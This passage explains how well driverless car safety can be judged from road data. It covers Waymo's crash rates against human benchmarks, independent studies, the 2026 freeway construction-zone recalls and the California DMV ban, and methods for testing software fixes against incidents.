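Approving a safety case means predicting how a car will perform, and the performance of cars already in service provides a check on such predictions. Most of the evidence comes from Waymo, because other operators publish little or no mileage data, which is needed to calculate a crash rate.

### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with a human benchmark:

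| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row represents about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58.

The gains vary by type of crash. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, but they had 15. The expected number of rear-end injury crashes was 169, and the actual number was 88. Careful driving can keep a car from hitting the vehicle in front, but it is less effective at preventing the car from being hit from behind.

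### How the human benchmark works

Waymo calculates the human crash rate from police records and official mileage estimates for the counties where its cars drive. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes, because an average US crash involves 1.8 vehicles and the fleet's rate is also per vehicle. It then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Finally, it raises the human injury rate because people don't report about 32 percent of injury crashes to the police. Without this step, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction would be 74 percent.

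Kusano and colleagues published this method in a peer-reviewed journal in 2025, after 56.7 million miles of Waymo driving. The comparison does not adjust for time of day, and the human drivers include some who are drunk or distracted and many who drive older cars. A study of insurance claims by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo partly addresses the difference in vehicle age. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90 percent fewer than drivers of recent models.

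The choice of area matters more. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), used police records for whole urban areas. Its rate for human drivers in the San Francisco area is 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. Correcting for unreported crashes would raise the first figure to only about 1.9. Most of the remaining gap probably exists because Waymo's benchmark focuses on the dense streets where its cars drive. Those streets are the fairer comparison, but the estimated reduction in injury crashes depends heavily on this adjustment. Against a human rate of 1.9, Waymo's current rate in San Francisco would be 64 percent lower instead of 90 percent lower.

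### What independent studies found

Companies have had to report even trivial contacts involving driverless cars, though human drivers would not report similar ones. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the descriptions of 736 incidents from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. They counted 159 that met this standard, of which 64 involved Waymo cars without a human driver. Those 64 crashes over 50 million miles give a crash rate 68 percent below that of human drivers, with a 95 percent interval of 60 to 75 percent.

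The result is strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers on city streets, because a different method and benchmark led to the same conclusion. The evidence is much weaker for individual types of crash. The rate of collisions with cyclists was 19 percent higher than for human drivers, but this figure is based on three crashes and is compatible with anything from 62 percent below the human rate to almost four times that rate. Waymo's longer record has nine injury crashes with cyclists, against 65 expected from its benchmark.

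Teoh and colleagues could not fully match the roads when comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or lower, compared with 8 percent of the human drivers' crashes. About half of the Waymo cars that crashed were also empty, so fewer people could be hurt.

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, measured how empty cars affect crash severity across several operators. Somebody was injured in 66 percent of the human drivers' crashes and 28 percent of the driverless cars' crashes, but the driverless figure was 44 percent when the car had people in it. Empty cars therefore account for about 42 percent of the difference in severity. They cannot explain all of Waymo's advantage, because airbags deploy even in empty cars, and Waymo's crashes with airbag deployment fell by 82 percent too.

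Both studies rely partly on descriptions written by the operators. Jang used a language model to classify these descriptions, and it identified only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle. Jang therefore used the contact points for rear-end crashes. Among the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle hit them from behind, while for human drivers the two numbers are equal.

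Checking such results is slow. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president says the current data collection system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

### What the record can show about deaths

Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant comparison. In Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers in the areas studied were involved in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, and Waymo's cars had none in their first 50 million miles. A fleet with the human rate would have had a one-in-three chance of also having none over that distance.

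At that rate, 271 million miles of driving would include about six fatal crashes. Zero or one would be good evidence of an improvement, but two could be luck. About three crashes involved a serious injury or a death, so no more than about three can have been fatal. The total of about three may rise, because Waymo adds a crash to this group only after a police report confirms the injury.

The mileage is now close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their figure assumes that the car causes no deaths and does not change. Waymo's total combines miles from all its software versions. Waymo also cites a simulation of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they are not evidence from public roads.

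### The freeway restrictions of 2026

Waymo's comparison excludes freeways, where its cars had their most serious known problem of 2026. The company began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's own account of what went wrong the following spring.

In April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs that closed freeway ramps and entered planned roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it introduced measures to help its cars better recognize closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and in June it recalled all 3,871 vehicles capable of driverless freeway travel.

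The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and let remote assistants do more to help a car that had entered one. Every driverless car had the update by 29 June. According to the recall report, freeway driving began to resume on 25 June. *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) dates the gradual return of passenger rides to late July.

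In November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Another appeared to try to get past a traffic break, in which police cars slow the traffic behind them. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), California's Department of Motor Vehicles concluded that driverless freeway operation posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". From 11 November, it barred Waymo from carrying passengers or testing without a driver on the state's freeways.

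Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere it had offered them. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. On 19 November, Nusca reported that the restriction would remain until Waymo showed that its cars could safely handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Meanwhile, Waymo continued its service on city streets and tested on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

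### How a safe average can hide a repeated failure

A car that enters a closed lane and hits nobody does not add to the crash rate. Even if some of these entries led to injuries, the rate might hardly change. Suppose a fleet drives 10 million miles a month and has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, or 6.7 a month. Suppose it also encounters 1,000 construction closures a month and enters 20 of them, and one of those entries adds an injury crash. The rate would rise to 0.77, which is still 80 percent below Waymo's human benchmark.

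People working at road closures would face one injury for every 1,000 closures the fleet met, and they would gain little from the cars' good record at junctions. The DMV therefore had reason to act on this specific danger without disputing Waymo's overall figures. It acted without waiting for the injuries needed to calculate a reliable injury rate for these closures.

### Which level of awareness failed

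Two other Waymo recalls help locate the problem. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns school buses, and its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns flooded roads.

| Situation | What the cars did | Where the failure probably lay |
|---|---|---|
| School bus with red lights flashing | Stopped or began to stop, then drove on too early | Comprehension or decision |
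| Flooded lane on a faster road | Detected the water and slowed, but might not stop | Decision |
| Closed ramps in Phoenix, April | Drove past the signs | Perception or comprehension |
| Coned-off lanes in the Bay Area, May | Drove between the cones | Comprehension, decision or both |
| Closure on US 101, November | Entered it | Cause not given by the DMV |
| Police traffic break, November | Appeared to try to pass | Probably comprehension |

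A car that steers between two cones has probably detected them as objects to avoid, but it may not have recognized that a row of cones closes a lane. The recall report also mentions cars "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", which describes a bad decision. Such a car might detect that a lane is closed and enter it anyway to avoid a vehicle ahead. The report joins the two explanations with "and/or", so outsiders cannot tell how many of the seven cars made each mistake.

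The traffic break is a different kind of problem because the danger depends on what another agent intends. A car that tries to pass slow police vehicles has presumably detected them, but to respond properly it must also recognize that they are holding traffic back on purpose.

Engineers can test these explanations separately. They can give the planner a correct description of the closure, including which lane is closed. If the car still enters that lane, the planner's decision is at fault. If it stays out, they can repeat the test with sensor data to see whether the car recognises the closure. Each test also needs versions with a competing hazard, such as a lorry braking in the open lane, because a car that stays behind the cones on an empty road may cross them to avoid the hazard.

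Neither version of the recall report describes how Waymo tested its correction. A few successful nights of testing prove little about a rare failure. As with the simulated roundabout entries, to show a failure rate below one in 1,000, a developer's test cars would have to encounter about 3,000 representative closures without entering any. At 50 closures a night, this would take two months. Returning cars to service in stages can supply some of this evidence, but the people working in the closures share the risk unless somebody in the car can intervene.

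### Comparing predictions with the road

Waymo considers predicted collision risk before releasing new software, but its data page gives only the crash rates observed afterwards. The low crash rate supports the conclusion that the cars were safe enough for city streets, but it does not show that the simulations behind that conclusion were accurate, since their errors could have cancelled out.

Published simulation results have a similar gap. *TeraSim* (2025) estimated 4.16 crashes per thousand miles for Autoware, and Liu and colleagues later estimated 3.01 for the same software. Neither study compares its estimate with Autoware's record on real roads, which would show which estimate is closer.

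For a fair comparison, a developer would have to publish its prediction before release, specifying the software version, the roads and the expected rate of each type of crash. Even then, testing the prediction would take time. Suppose a developer predicts 0.6 injury crashes per million miles. Over 10 million miles, it should expect six crashes, but any number from two to eleven would be consistent with the prediction. If the true rate were 0.9, the count would fall outside that range, and so reveal the error, only about one time in five.

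Events such as hard braking or entering a closed lane happen more often than crashes, so checking predictions against them would reveal a bad prediction sooner. It would also test whether the simulator gets the circumstances right, which a total crash rate cannot do.

### Turning incidents into tests

An incident on the road gives developers a scenario that they may not have thought of. They can turn it into a simulation test as follows:

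1. They reconstruct the road, the signs and the movements of everyone involved from the car's recordings.
2. They run the original software and check that it makes the same mistake. If it doesn't, the simulation lacks something that mattered.
3. They replace the recorded road users with ones that react.
4. They vary the details, such as the spacing of the cones, the lighting and the traffic.
5. They run the corrected software on all these versions, and keep them as tests for every later release.

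Engineers risk fitting the software only to the incidents they have. A car could learn to stay out of every reconstructed closure because all of them had the same orange signs, and then enter one marked only by a police car. Waymo's measures after April dealt with closures that its cars had failed to recognise from ramp signs, and in May its cars entered closed lanes by driving between cones. The November entries may have resulted from a similar gap in coverage or from a fault in the new software.

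Developers can check for this by withholding some incidents from the engineers who write the correction. A small set is weak evidence, though. If the new software passes all six withheld incidents, its true failure rate in similar cases could still be as high as 39 percent. A harder test would include closures from cities whose data the engineers did not use for the correction, and new closures built by an independent team.

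The tests also need to include harmless scenes that look like the incidents. Software that slows down whenever it might be in a construction zone could brake for cones stacked on the shoulder of an open freeway, where the driver behind does not expect it.
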